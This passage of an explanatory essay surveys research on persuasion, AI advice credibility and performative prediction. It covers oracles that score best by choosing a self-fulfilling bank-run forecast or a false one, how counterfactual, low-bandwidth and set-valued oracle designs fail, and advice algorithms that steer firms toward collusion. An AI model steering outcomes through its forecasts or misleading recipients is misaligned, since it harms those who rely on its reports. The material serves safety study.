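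In an example from Lipnowski and colleagues, a government wants a firm to invest as much as possible, and the central bank writes a report that the government may influence. The firm can make a large investment (2), a small one (1) or none. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. A large investment earns 1 in a good economy and loses 1 in a bad one, while a small investment earns 0.75 or loses 0.25.

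| Chance that the report follows the announced rule | Average investment | Firm's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 75% or more | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 1.40 | 0.30 |
| 66.7% | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Less than 66.7% | 1.00 | 0.25 |

As the government's credibility falls from three quarters to two thirds, it has to commission a more honest report to keep the firm's trust, and the firm earns more. Below two thirds, no report can justify a large investment, so the government reveals nothing and the firm makes a small one. The firm therefore earns the most when the government is only just credible enough to support a large investment.

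In this kind of model, the adviser cares only about the recipient's action. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that in such models, whenever commitment has any value, a sudden collapse like this one occurs for some prior and some level of credibility. The collapse rarely occurs right at full credibility, so results that assume perfect commitment usually still hold when commitment is slightly imperfect.

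The 2019 version of *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* adds that an adviser who speaks publicly especially wants its reports to be protected from its own influence in bad states. In the single-firm example, a free adviser says "invest" in the good state, as its rule would have required, so only interference in the bad state damages its credibility.

### What happens in the laboratory

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested partial commitment on 384 New York University undergraduates in 24 sessions. In each of 25 rounds, a computer drew a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing the colour correctly, and the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red. The sender first chose a signalling rule, which the receiver saw. The sender then learned the colour and, except in sessions with full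 commitment, could revise the rule without the receiver seeing the change. The original rule determined the message with probability 20%, 80% or 100%, depending on the session.

In half the sessions, senders could claim either colour, whatever the ball's actual colour. In the other half, they had to tell the truth or stay silent. This truth requirement reverses the predicted effect of commitment. A sender who can't lie or commit has to reveal red balls, and receivers then infer that silence means blue. If the same sender can commit, it does better to stay silent about every red ball and some blue ones.

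Fréchette and colleagues measured information by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess of a receiver who updates correctly. A correlation of 0 means no information, and 1 means full disclosure.

| Chance that the original rule applies | False claims allowed: predicted | Observed | Only true claims allowed: predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
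| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Commitment changed the amount of information in the predicted direction in both cases, but by less than predicted. When senders could lie, their messages were about as informative at 80% commitment as at 100%, which also fits the theory because the threshold in this game is 50%. Senders at 80% used their freedom to revise as expected, reducing the correlation from the 0.43 implied by their original rules to 0.02.

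Receivers also responded to commitment. When senders could lie but were fully committed to their original rule, receivers were 40 percentage points more likely to guess red after a "red" message if that rule made the message more likely true than false. At 20% commitment, the difference was only 6 points. Receivers still made many mistakes, and even with full commitment the correlation between the ball's color and their actual guesses was only 0.22.

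Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of the gap between theory and behaviour to senders who ignored their ability to commit and chose the rule they would have chosen without it. An AI system trained to maximise investment might not make this mistake, so the experiment may understate how much commitment would help it. The experiment also suggests that recipients benefit more from a ban on false claims than from commitment. If the single firm's adviser could withhold evidence but not misstate it, the theory predicts full disclosure whenever the adviser's commitment is below two thirds.

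Fréchette and colleagues review earlier cheap-talk experiments in which senders revealed more than predicted and receivers trusted them too much. An uncommitted adviser may therefore still have considerable influence over real people, but those who trust it too much lose the protection of reading its messages correctly.

### What binds a deployed AI model

A deployed model with fixed weights and settings has a kind of signalling rule. Its developer sets that rule before any particular firm asks a question, as the commitment model requires. The deployed model receives the evidence before it answers, but this alone does not conflict with commitment, because a signalling rule is also a fixed way of responding to the state.

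But fixed weights give the adviser the benefit of commitment only if recipients have some way of knowing the rule. Suppose the firm can't observe the rule and believes that the model recommends investment in half of the bad states. The developer could then train the model to recommend investment in all of them without changing the firm's behaviour, which depends on what the firm expects and not on the weights. A firm that understands this ignores the advice, as it would with cheap talk.

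Recipients can learn what the developer intends from published behaviour rules, and an outside audit can check whether the model complies. The audit has to concentrate on cases where the developer would gain from a breach. Suppose the published rule is full disclosure, and a model follows it in every good state but in only 30% of bad ones. In the other 70% of bad states, it says "invest". The firm should ignore that advice, even though the model's overall compliance rate of 65% seems to exceed the 50% that the single firm's adviser needed.

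Recipients can estimate the rule from a track record. Under the adviser's best committed rule, two thirds of "invest" recommendations turn out well, compared with half if the model always recommends investing. A firm could distinguish these two rules with about 90 recommendations, accepting a 5% chance of error either way. It would need about 5,300 to distinguish a model that recommends investment in 50% of bad states from one that does so in 55%. If the developer updates the model before then, the firm has to start again, unless it knows that the update did not change this behaviour. Records from other users may not help much, since the model may apply a different rule to a differently worded question.

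A record also has to give the developer a reason to keep to the rule. *Persuasion for the long run* models an adviser whose credibility comes only from its wish to maintain a public record of accuracy. If recipients see all the feedback, persuasion often requires them to punish the adviser even when it has done nothing wrong, because a bad "invest" recommendation, for example, could be either a breach or an error that the rule allows. If the record shows only coarse summary statistics, as on many online platforms, the adviser can achieve everything it could with full commitment, without this punishment. *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (2020) also finds support for the commitment assumption in repeated advice when lying is bad enough for the sender. Training a model to avoid false statements might deter lying in a similar way, but recipients would still need evidence that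 the training had worked.

Farrell and Gibbons's analysis also applies to AI models, because most conversations with them are private. A model can tell each user something different, so the presence of one user doesn't keep it honest with another. An auditor who reads the logs becomes a second audience to every conversation. The auditor can make the advice credible if the developer loses more when the auditor sees a misleading answer than it gains from the user's response to that answer. But if the developer mainly wants to reassure the auditor, the model may become less candid with users. Farrell and Gibbons make the same point about letters of recommendation, which may be less honest if the candidate will read them.

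The commitment model best fits a rating or alert service that keeps the same version for a long time, answers standard questions and publishes its results. It fits a single conversation worst. Between these extremes, the theory of partial commitment implies that the adviser doesn't need to be reliable all the time, but that a small loss of trust may suddenly end its influence over a careful recipient.

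A recipient that can't inspect the rule can still impose its own. *Managing Persuasion Robustly* (2023) studies quotas, which limit how often the recipient will act on a given message, and credits Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2007) with showing that quotas can draw information out of an adviser who wants the same action in every state. Suppose the single firm faces 100 separate investment decisions and announces that it will invest in exactly 50 of them and let the adviser choose which. The adviser cares only about the total, so it no longer gains by recommending bad investments over good ones. If it picks good ones wherever it can, the firm earns about 0.22 per decision, compared with 0.25 under full disclosure. The firm earns slightly less because the number of good investments won't always be exactly 50.

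## Forecasts that change the event they predict

Most of the advisers so far wanted a particular outcome, such as more investment or a yes vote. But an AI system's developer chooses what to reward, and could reward only accuracy. The system would then seem to have no reason to prefer one response to its advice over another.

For many questions, a proper scoring rule gives forecasters a reason to report their true beliefs, because doing so gives them the highest expected score. Under squared error, for example, a forecaster who announces probability p loses (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. An adviser that knew the state and was scored this way would report it to the single firm, which would then earn its full-disclosure profit of 0.25.

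The proof that honesty is the forecaster's best strategy assumes that the forecast has no effect on the event. That holds for the firm's state, but not for share prices, shortages or bank runs, which depend on how readers react. A forecast is called performative if publishing it changes the probability of the event.

### A bank that fails because of the forecast

Suppose an oracle publishes the probability that a certain bank will fail this month. Depositors take the forecast at face value and withdraw their money if it is 30% or more. If they stay, the bank fails with probability 5%. If they withdraw, it fails with probability 98%. (The numbers are invented.)

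Two forecasts are accurate if the oracle announces them. A forecast of 5% keeps depositors calm, and the bank then fails 5% of the time. A forecast of 98% starts a run, and the bank then fails 98% of the time. Announcing any other forecast makes it wrong. For example, announcing 20% makes the true probability 5%, and announcing 50% makes it 98%.

If f(p) is the probability of failure after the oracle announces p, a forecast p is a fixed point when f(p) = p, meaning that it is still correct once people have read it. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that such a forecast exists whenever f is continuous. They were replying to earlier claims that publicly predicting a social event must make the prediction wrong.

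Withdrawals are strategic complements, so a higher forecast makes the bank more likely to fail, which is why it has more than one fixed point. If readers' reactions work against the forecast, as when drivers avoid a road after hearing that it will be busy, there is at most one fixed point and may be none. Suppose a regulator rescues a bank only if the forecast is at least 50%, and the bank fails 10% of the time with a rescue and 90% without one. Then no forecast is correct once it is published. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) requires a published forecast to be a fixed point. Because there may be several or none, it also allows its system to publish no prediction.

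At a fixed point, the expected squared error is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p). For the first bank, this is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 if the oracle announces 5%, and 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196 if it announces 98%. An oracle that minimises its expected error therefore announces a 98% chance of a run. This forecast is honest and nearly always right, but announcing it almost certainly destroys the bank. The logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models, also favours the 98% forecast.

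The oracle chooses whichever outcome is easier to predict, whether or not that is failure. If the bank failed only 1% of the time when depositors stayed, the calm forecast would have an expected error of 0.0099, and the same oracle would keep the bank open. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that even a purely predictive AI may in effect be free to choose which self-fulfilling prophecy to give. With two firms, the adviser had to consider which equilibrium they would play, but here the forecast selects the equilibrium.

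The developer could add a penalty for each bank failure. The scoring rule would still be proper, because the penalty doesn't depend on the forecast. Any penalty above 0.03 would make the oracle announce 5%. But the developer would be telling the oracle which outcomes to bring about. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Rubi and Johannes object that asking an oracle to choose the better prophecy raises the same problem as building an AI that acts directly: someone has to specify its goals, which the oracle design was meant to avoid.

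### When the best-scoring forecast is false

The oracle's best forecast for this bank is a fixed point only because small changes in the forecast don't affect depositors. Usually they would have some effect. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example of a bank for which

f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

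Its fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. The expected squared errors work out as follows:

| Announced probability of failure | True probability after the announcement | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The oracle does equally well with either honest forecast, 10% or 90%, but it does best by falsely announcing that the bank is certain to fail.

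The expected error is the sum of (p − f(p))², which measures how wrong the forecast is, and f(p)(1 − f(p)), which measures how unpredictable the event is. A small exaggeration near a fixed point adds very little to the first term, because the gap between p and f(p) is squared. It also pushes the event closer to certainty, which reduces the second term roughly in proportion to the size of the exaggeration. Some exaggeration therefore nearly always lowers the expected error.

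Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases where the only fixed point is not the best-scoring forecast, even though the world dampens the forecast's influence. They also show that, if f is drawn at random from a reasonably smooth distribution, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point with all probabilities strictly between 0 and 1.

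Suppose another bank has a single fixed point at 30%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the chance of failure by a quarter of a point. The oracle then announces 20%, but the true probability is 27.5%, a gap of 7.5 percentage points. For squared error and a yes-or-no question, Oesterheld and colleagues limit this gap to the slope of f times the forecast's distance from 50%. The gap here equals that limit, 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075. In their simulation of 948 random cases with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10.

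For yes-or-no questions, a developer who knows a limit on how strongly the forecast affects the event can choose a different scoring rule, one that makes the highest-scoring forecast as close to the truth as desired. But the rule has to penalize errors vastly more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare it to paying a human forecaster millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule achieves this. Even when a rule works, it still favors either the highest or the lowest fixed point, so the oracle may still give the forecast that leads to the run.

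### Whether a trained oracle would steer its readers

These results assume that the oracle looks for the best-scoring forecast and takes its own influence into account. Rubi and Johannes doubt that training would necessarily produce such a system. In historical data, the oracle's forecasts never affected the outcomes, so a system that reports its probability estimates scores as well as one that maximises its expected score. Reporting is also the simpler policy, since the maximiser has to calculate the same estimates and then work out what to announce. If forecasts of 80% and 30% would each prove accurate once announced, a maximiser picks 80%, while a system that reports its estimates has no reason to favour either.

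Good results on historical data can't show which policy the system has learned. Rubi and Johannes say that an oracle that ignored all effects of its predictions would be ideal for safety, but is unlikely to arise by default, and that nobody knows how to train for it. An oracle that optimized its total accuracy over many questions would be worse, because it might give up accuracy now to get easier questions later.

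Some training methods also give an oracle no preference between fixed points. Oesterheld and colleagues discuss methods that treat the latest outcome as given while adjusting the forecast to match it. For the first bank, a forecast that starts at 20% would move to 5% and stay there, while one that starts at 40% would move to 98%. The final forecast is accurate in both cases. Whether the bank survives depends on the starting forecast, which may be an accident of training, so an oracle can cause a run even if its training gave it no preference for one.

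### Testing the remedies on the bank

Several proposals try to remove the oracle's incentive or its freedom to choose. To compare them, we need to know how likely the bank is to fail when nobody reads a forecast. Suppose rumours sometimes start a run, so that the probability is 20% in a quiet month and 35% in a nervous one.

| How the oracle works | Forecast in a quiet month | Bank then fails | Forecast in a nervous month | Bank then fails |
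|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | – | 20% | – | 35% |
| Paid for accuracy | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Scored only when nobody reads the answer | 20% | 5% | 35% | 98% |
| Can answer only "yes" or "no" | "yes" | 98% | "yes" | 98% |
| Reports a set of probabilities fixed by a rule | 5% to 20% | 5% | 35% to 98% | 98% |

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle is scored only when nobody reads its answer. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone, waits to see what happens and scores the answer automatically. The rest of the time, people can read the answer, but the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before they do. It therefore does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its forecast. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, explain that this removes the incentive to steer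 because the oracle gains nothing from influencing the people who see its answer.

The drawback is that the forecast is usually wrong once people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed the company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6, whereas a forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error fell to zero when its predictions were hidden but not when people could see them.

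In the bank example, the counterfactual forecast is too high in a quiet month and far too low in a month when depositors are nervous, because publishing it then starts the run. Depositors who know how the oracle works will realise that 35% is not the chance of failure after publication, but they still have to guess what other depositors will do.

Whether this matters depends on why someone is asking. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, points out that people who ask about risks want predictions that lead someone to prevent the predicted outcome. A regulator who privately asks which banks will fail if nobody intervenes needs the counterfactual answer, but a depositor who wants to know whether her money is safe does not. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to counterfactual answers more generally. Once someone has read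 the answer, the assumption that nobody would read it is false, so the answer does not describe the actual world.

The design also limits people to questions whose answers the automatic system can check. If the question is whether a medical treatment will work, someone has to test it even when the answer stays hidden. Waiting for hidden cases also slows training. Holtman's version hides answers only in an imagined world that the oracle uses for planning, but the oracle then has to predict how people would respond to a blank screen without having seen it happen. Holtman suggests that the oracle could learn this from cases where people received answers to unrelated questions.

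**Limiting the answers.** Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a short list of answers that its users consider safe. This is meant to stop a powerful system from hiding a manipulative message in a long reply. It doesn't help the bank, because the single word "yes" is enough to start the run. When asked whether the bank will fail, the oracle would be right 98% of the time if it answered "yes" and 95% of the time if it answered "no", so it answers "yes".

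**Asking only about things the answer won't change.** Armstrong and O'Rourke recognise this danger and recommend using a low-bandwidth oracle only for suitable questions. The best are those whose answer doesn't depend on whether anyone reads it. They also accept questions where publishing an answer doesn't change which answer is best. The bank question is unsuitable because the best answer is "no" if nobody reads it and "yes" if everyone does. The depositors could instead ask what share of the bank's loans was overdue yesterday. A worrying answer might still start a run, but the oracle couldn't make its answer more accurate by causing one. However, depositors would no longer get a forecast of what they care about, which depends on each other's behaviour.

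**Reporting a set of probabilities.** Heitzig wants to take away the oracle's choice between fixed points but keep the forecast's influence, since people consult oracles to act on what they learn. The oracle reports a set of probabilities instead of a single number. Requiring only that the set contain the true probability after publication is not enough. The sets {5%} and {98%} would both pass, so the oracle would still have a choice. The useless answer "between 0 and 100%" would also pass.

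Heitzig's stronger condition allows for readers who narrow the answer down and act on only part of it. If C is the reported set and f(C′) is the true probability when readers act on some part C′, the condition is

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

The set must contain exactly the probabilities that result from the different ways of reading the answer. The empty set counts as one of the parts and stands for no answer, so the no-forecast probability always belongs to the set. The oracle reports the smallest set that meets this condition, which exists by the Knaster–Tarski theorem.

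In practice, Heitzig suggests restricting answers to intervals. The oracle can then build its answer step by step. In a quiet month, it starts with the no-forecast probability of 20%. If depositors acted on 20%, the bank would fail 5% of the time, so the interval grows to 5–20%. Any part of that interval would keep depositors calm and lead to 5%, which is already included, so the oracle stops. In a nervous month, the same steps lead from 35% to 98%. Heitzig proves that the answer always runs from the no-forecast probability to the fixed point that readers would reach by repeatedly updating their forecast, provided that their reaction is continuous and never falls as the forecast rises, and that a range of values never provokes a reaction outside the reactions to the values in it. (The bank's reaction jumps, but the steps still work.)

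This removes the oracle's discretion but not the danger to the bank. If the no-forecast probability is 29%, the oracle reports 5–29% and the bank probably survives. If it is 31%, the oracle reports 31–98% and starts a run. Heitzig also offers a version in which the reported range must include every fixed point. For the bank, this would be 5–98%, which treats both outcomes equally but gives depositors very little information. Heitzig leaves open which version is better.

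To build the set, the oracle also needs to know how people would respond to forecasts it never publishes, but it can learn only from the outcome of the one it publishes. Heitzig lists this problem among the open questions.

### Several oracles at once

A counterfactual oracle forecasts what would happen if nobody read its forecast, but people may still read another oracle's. Rubi and Johannes imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each asking a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts a world in which its own answer is hidden and the other's is public, so the two forecasts are in equilibrium only at a fixed point.

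The same happens with the bank. If the second oracle announces 98%, depositors run even when the first oracle's answer is hidden, so the first oracle should also announce 98%. If the second announces 5%, the first should too. A forecast of 20% is no longer stable, because it would keep depositors calm and the other oracle would then predict 5%. Neither oracle can gain by causing a run, but both may still announce 98%, which would cause one.

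This can happen even with a single developer. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question when the first one's answer is hidden, and Rubi and Johannes expect users to do that, perhaps in different words. Hiding all the oracles' answers at once would solve the problem, but competing companies would have to coordinate. Low-bandwidth oracles have a similar weakness. If two oracles each supply five bits of a ten-bit answer, the halves may be harmless separately but form a dangerous message together. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this safe only if the first oracle's reward can be settled before the second one runs.

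Having many forecasters can also help. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a prediction market ends up close to a fixed point if each trader has little weight in the market price. No trader can then move the event much, so each does best by forecasting it accurately. This makes the market's forecast honest, but it could still be a forecast of a run.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) uses competition to remove forecasters' incentive to steer decisions. Suppose a central bank is deciding whether to guarantee a bank's deposits, and the bank has a 5% chance of failing with a guarantee and a 98% chance without one. The central bank asks an oracle for a forecast under each option, but can score only the forecast for the option it chooses. A single oracle could claim that the bank will almost certainly fail even with a guarantee, so that the central bank doesn't give one and the oracle is scored on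 the more predictable outcome. With two oracles, the central bank can score each on how much better it predicts than the other. If both know the true probabilities, a more predictable outcome helps them equally, so neither gains by steering the decision. The paper proves that only zero-sum competition of this kind has this property. In a toy environment, models trained this way did not learn to steer. The training also stopped models that already steered from doing so, faster and more fully than just taking away the incentive.

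The forecasts have to be conditional on the decision, though. Suppose the two oracles instead compete to predict whether the first bank will fail, and depositors react to the average of their forecasts. If both announce 5%, either one could switch to 98%, push the average to 51.5% and start a run. The oracle that switched would have an expected error of 0.02, compared with 0.88 for its rival. If both announce 98%, neither can stop the run alone, because even a forecast of zero would leave the average at 49%. The run is therefore the only equilibrium when the oracles compete in this way.

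### Experiments with AI predictions

The bank example assumes that people take an AI's forecast seriously. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tests this assumption in four preregistered online studies with 1,305 participants. The studies use Newcomb's paradox, a thought experiment about a being that predicts people's choices. Box A always contains $1. Box B contains $3 if an AI has predicted that the participant will take only Box B, and nothing if it has predicted that the participant will take both. The contents are already settled when the participant chooses, so taking both boxes always earns a dollar more than taking only Box B.

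| Study | Participants | Gave up the sure reward when an AI predicted | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 41% | 26% with a random wheel |
| 2 | 601 | 45%, or 42% after chatting with the AI | 15.3% with a random mechanism |
| 3 (everyday scenarios) | 303 | 26.7% | 10.6% with no prediction, 36.6% with a human expert |

Across the first two studies, the AI label multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). Naito and Shirado estimate that the AI groups earned between 10.7% and 42.9% less than a group in which everyone takes both boxes, depending on what the AI predicts. Some people in the control groups also gave up the dollar, so the label accounts for only part of this loss.

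In the fourth study, 201 participants made the same choice five times and saw the result after each round. For half of them, the AI always predicted that they would take only Box B, and for the other half, that they would take both boxes. Its overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% over the five rounds, although its predictions never changed. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. The improvement came from the group predicted to take both boxes. Their Box B was always empty, so they may just have learned to take both boxes to get the dollar. Even so, 30.6% of them took only Box B in the last round, twice the rate with a random mechanism in the second study.

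The AI in these studies made no real predictions. Participants knew nothing about its accuracy, but those in the second study guessed it was right about 62% of the time. A system with a proven record might have a stronger effect. The comparison with human experts suggests that people respond to the authority of the prediction rather than to AI specifically.

Outside the laboratory, a prediction's influence is harder to separate from its accuracy. In *It became a self-fulfilling prophecy* (2026), a study of apps that track menstrual cycles, three of the researchers noticed symptoms after an app had predicted them, but those predictions may simply have been accurate.

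Naito and Shirado's participants also chose alone, and nobody's payoff depended on what the others did. The studies show that people may change their behaviour because an AI claims to have predicted it. They don't test the other step in a bank run, in which each depositor reacts to what they expect the forecast to make everyone else do.

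## Rival producers who follow an algorithm's recommendations

Most of the advisers discussed so far had influence because their signals depended on information the recipients lacked. An adviser without such information could still raise rival firms' profits if it persuaded them all to produce less, which would raise the price. *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues, 2025) found that people playing the role of firms produced less when given such advice, even though in theory it should fail because each firm would earn more by ignoring it.

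The experiment uses a Cournot market, in which firms compete by choosing quantities. Three firms each choose an output between 0 and 100. The price is 100 minus their total output, or zero if the total exceeds 100, and each unit costs 1 to make. If a firm produces q and its rivals together produce R, it earns q × (99 − R − q), so its best response is q = (99 − R)/2. All three firms are at their best response only when each produces 24.75.

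| What the firms produce | Profit per firm |
|---|---|
| 24.75 each (equilibrium) | 613 |
| 16.50 each (highest joint profit) | 817 |
| 33 for one firm, 16.50 for the other two | 1,089 for the first, 545 for each of the others |

If an adviser recommends an output of 16.50 to every firm and they all obey, each earns 204 more than in equilibrium. But a firm that expects the others to obey can earn a further 272 by producing 33 instead.

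### Why no clever recommendation helps

The adviser improved on every public signal by sending drivers different recommendations, but no such scheme works with these firms. Suppose one firm ignores its recommendation and always produces 24.75 units while the other two obey. The gains from doing this, calculated separately for each of the three firms, add up to (Q − 74.25)², where Q is the total recommended output. This sum is positive unless Q is exactly 74.25. (Above 100 units the price is zero and the formula changes, but the sum is still positive.) The obedience constraints require that no firm gain on average by disobeying, so the sum cannot be positive on average, and Q must always be 74.25.

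A firm that hears a recommendation of q knows that its rivals will produce 74.25 − q in total. Its best response is halfway between q and 24.75, so it obeys only if q is 24.75. The game therefore has a single correlated equilibrium, which is also its only Nash equilibrium. An adviser with no private information about the state of the world cannot get rational firms to produce any other amount.

Participants played for 25 periods and knew when the game would end, but this does not change the prediction. Nobody can retaliate after period 25, so every firm should produce 24.75 then. This means no firm can credibly threaten to punish others in period 25 for what they produce in period 24, so every firm should also produce 24.75 in period 24, and so on back to the first period.

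### What the participants did

Rebholz and colleagues recruited participants in the UK through the online platform Prolific and analysed data from 129 of them, in 43 fixed groups of three. After each period, participants saw everyone's output, the price and their own profit. Total profit determined how many tickets each participant had in a lottery for four £15 prizes. There were four conditions:

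- No advice.
- Individual advice, which recommended the firm's best response to its rivals' output in the previous period.
- Shared advice, which showed all three firms the average of their best responses.
- Individual advice with a bias, which recommended 8.25 units less than the best response. This is the distance between 24.75 and 16.50.

All recommendations included random noise. In the first period, when there was no earlier output to respond to, the algorithm drew its advice from a distribution centred on 55, which was deliberately too high. The instructions stated whether the advice each participant received was individual or shared, and that the algorithm trained on all players' decisions, but they did not mention the bias.

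The straight lines that Rebholz and colleagues fitted to each group's results imply the following values for the last period:

| Advice | Output per firm | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 435 |
| Shared, unbiased | 27.5 | 448 |
| Individual, unbiased | 24.9 | 591 |
| Individual, biased downward | 21.5 | 700 |

Firms with biased advice ended 6.13 units below those with no advice and 3.40 below those with unbiased individual advice. The larger figure overstates how much the firms colluded, because firms without advice had drifted almost three units above the equilibrium. The 3.40-unit difference is a better measure of the bias's effect, but it was only narrowly significant (p = 0.042), with only about eleven groups in each condition.

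The evidence on profit is weaker. The biased group ended with significantly higher profits per firm than the group without advice (by 265) and the group with shared advice (by 252). Its advantage of 109 over the group with unbiased individual advice was not significant (p = 0.086). The high profits also came late. On the fitted line, the biased group passed the equilibrium profit of 613 only around period 16, and its average over the whole game was about 583.

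Output fell over time in the biased group, but not significantly faster than in the group with unbiased individual advice. The three groups with advice did not differ significantly in how quickly they approached the equilibrium or in how much they trusted the algorithm. Average trust scores were between 3.07 and 3.29 on a five-point scale, so participants with biased advice apparently did not become suspicious of it.

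### What the biased advice recommended

The biased algorithm started from the best response, so it did not recommend 16.50 every period. If all three firms had each produced 16.50, the joint-profit maximum, the best response would have been 33 and the algorithm would have recommended 24.75, the equilibrium quantity.

The advice would stop changing if each firm produced about 20.6, which would earn each firm 766. Firms that always obeyed wouldn't necessarily reach that output. If three firms each produced 30, the algorithm would recommend 11.25 (ignoring the noise), and if they obeyed, it would next recommend 30 again. Firms that moved only part of the way towards the recommended output each period would gradually approach 20.6, and the participants' final output of 21.5 was close to that.

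This also means that a firm loses much less by following the advice than it would by following a recommendation of 16.50. In this market, a firm whose output differs from its best response by some number of units loses the square of that number in profit. If its rivals repeat their last outputs, a firm that follows the biased advice exactly therefore loses 8.25², or about 68, per period. A firm that produces 16.50 when the others do loses about 272. Rebholz and colleagues showed that people can resist, or fail to notice, a fairly small temptation to deviate from the advice, but they did not test the larger one.

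### Why output fell

Participants seem to have deferred to the algorithm, but only partly. Those with advice produced more than the others in the first few periods, apparently because they followed the initial recommendation of about 55. If all three firms had produced that much, the price would have been zero and each would have lost money. *Algorithmic price recommendations and collusion* (Hunold and Werner, 2025) cites earlier work by Sonntag and Zizzo in which authoritative recommendations lowered output in a Cournot market. Still, participants with biased advice stayed about 6.5 units away from the recommendation on average, and this gap did not shrink over the 25 periods. Rebholz and colleagues can't tell whether participants took the advice as information or merely as an anchor, a number that pulls choices towards it whether or not it means anything.

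Repeated play is a more familiar explanation for collusion. If the game had no fixed end, each firm could produce 16.50 and threaten to return to 24.75 forever if anyone cheated. This would work if the chance of another period was at least 272/(1,089 − 613), or 57%. People might treat a 25-period game like an endless one until it was nearly over. However, all four groups played the same repeated game, and without advice the participants increased their output. The algorithm also didn't punish cheating. If one firm raised its output by 10 units, the algorithm recommended that each rival cut its output by 5, which made cheating even more profitable.

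The participants' ignorance of the bias seems to explain more. The theory assumes that recipients know the adviser's rule, and firms that knew this one would have added 8.25 to every recommendation. Participants could in principle have discovered the bias, since they saw all the outputs and had practised calculating market outcomes. But they would have had to detect a loss of 68 per period amid random noise and their rivals' changing behaviour. They also had little reason to try, because the lottery was worth less than 50 pence per participant on average.

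A single firm that takes biased advice at face value loses money. When all the firms do so, each loses a little by following its own advice but gains more because its rivals follow theirs. The table shows where output would settle if some firms treated the biased advice as their best response and the others calculated their true best response.

| Firms that follow the biased advice | Output and profit of a firm that follows it | Output and profit of a firm that doesn't |
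|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.75, earning 613 |
| One | 12.4, earning 357 | 28.9, earning 834 |
| Two | 16.5, earning 545 | 33, earning 1,089 |
| All three | 20.6, earning 766 | – |

A firm earns more if it doesn't follow the advice, whatever the others do. The collusion therefore depends on all three firms remaining unaware of this. A firm that experimented for a few periods would see its profit keep rising, because the algorithm would recommend that its rivals produce less. Rebholz and colleagues note that a few participants may have exploited their competitors, which group averages would hide.

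The experiment did not vary what participants knew about the algorithm, so it can't confirm this explanation. A fifth condition, in which everyone learned of the bias in advance, would test it directly. If output still fell, habit or a shared wish to cooperate would be a better explanation.

### When sellers know what the algorithm is for

Hunold and Werner did tell participants what their algorithms were for, and on average the advice did not produce collusion. In their experiment, 162 participants acted as sellers in markets of three. Each chose a whole-number price from 1 to 10. The seller with the lowest price served all 30 customers, and sellers who tied for the lowest price split them equally. The game had a 95% chance of continuing after each round, so nobody knew which round would be the last, unlike in the Cournot experiment.

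All three sellers in a market saw the same recommended price. The sellers were told in the instructions that the algorithm was meant to raise their joint long-term profits and that they could choose another price.

Hunold and Werner designed one algorithm so that rational sellers would be willing to follow it. It recommended a price of 10 until somebody charged something else, then recommended a price of 1 for three rounds before returning to 10. If everyone charges 10, each seller earns 100 per round. A seller who charges 9 while the others charge 10 earns 270, a gain of 170. Each round at a price of 1 then costs that seller 90 compared with a round at 10. Allowing for the chance that the game ends first, two such rounds cost 167 and three cost 244, so at least three are needed to make cheating unprofitable.

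The other algorithm recommended a milder punishment for price cuts, like the ones people in earlier experiments tended to choose. After a price cut, it recommended matching the lowest price of the previous round, then returning to 10 once all sellers charged the same price. A seller who cut the price to 9 would gain 170 and lose at most 10 in the next round if everyone then followed the advice, so rational sellers would not follow this algorithm.

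Sellers followed the recommendations only partly. Each increase of 1 in the recommended price raised the price a seller charged by 0.2 to 0.57, depending on the algorithm and the statistical model. When the algorithms recommended 10, sellers charged 3.55 less than that on average, and when the algorithms recommended a punishment, sellers charged 1.77 more than recommended. In 86% of markets, at least one seller departed from the advice in the first round.

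| Average market price, by group of nine participants | Lowest group | Median | Highest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 2.62 | 4.42 | 4.94 |
| Three-round punishment | 1.45 | 4.71 | 7.96 |
| Gentle punishment | 1.71 | 2.77 | 3.50 |

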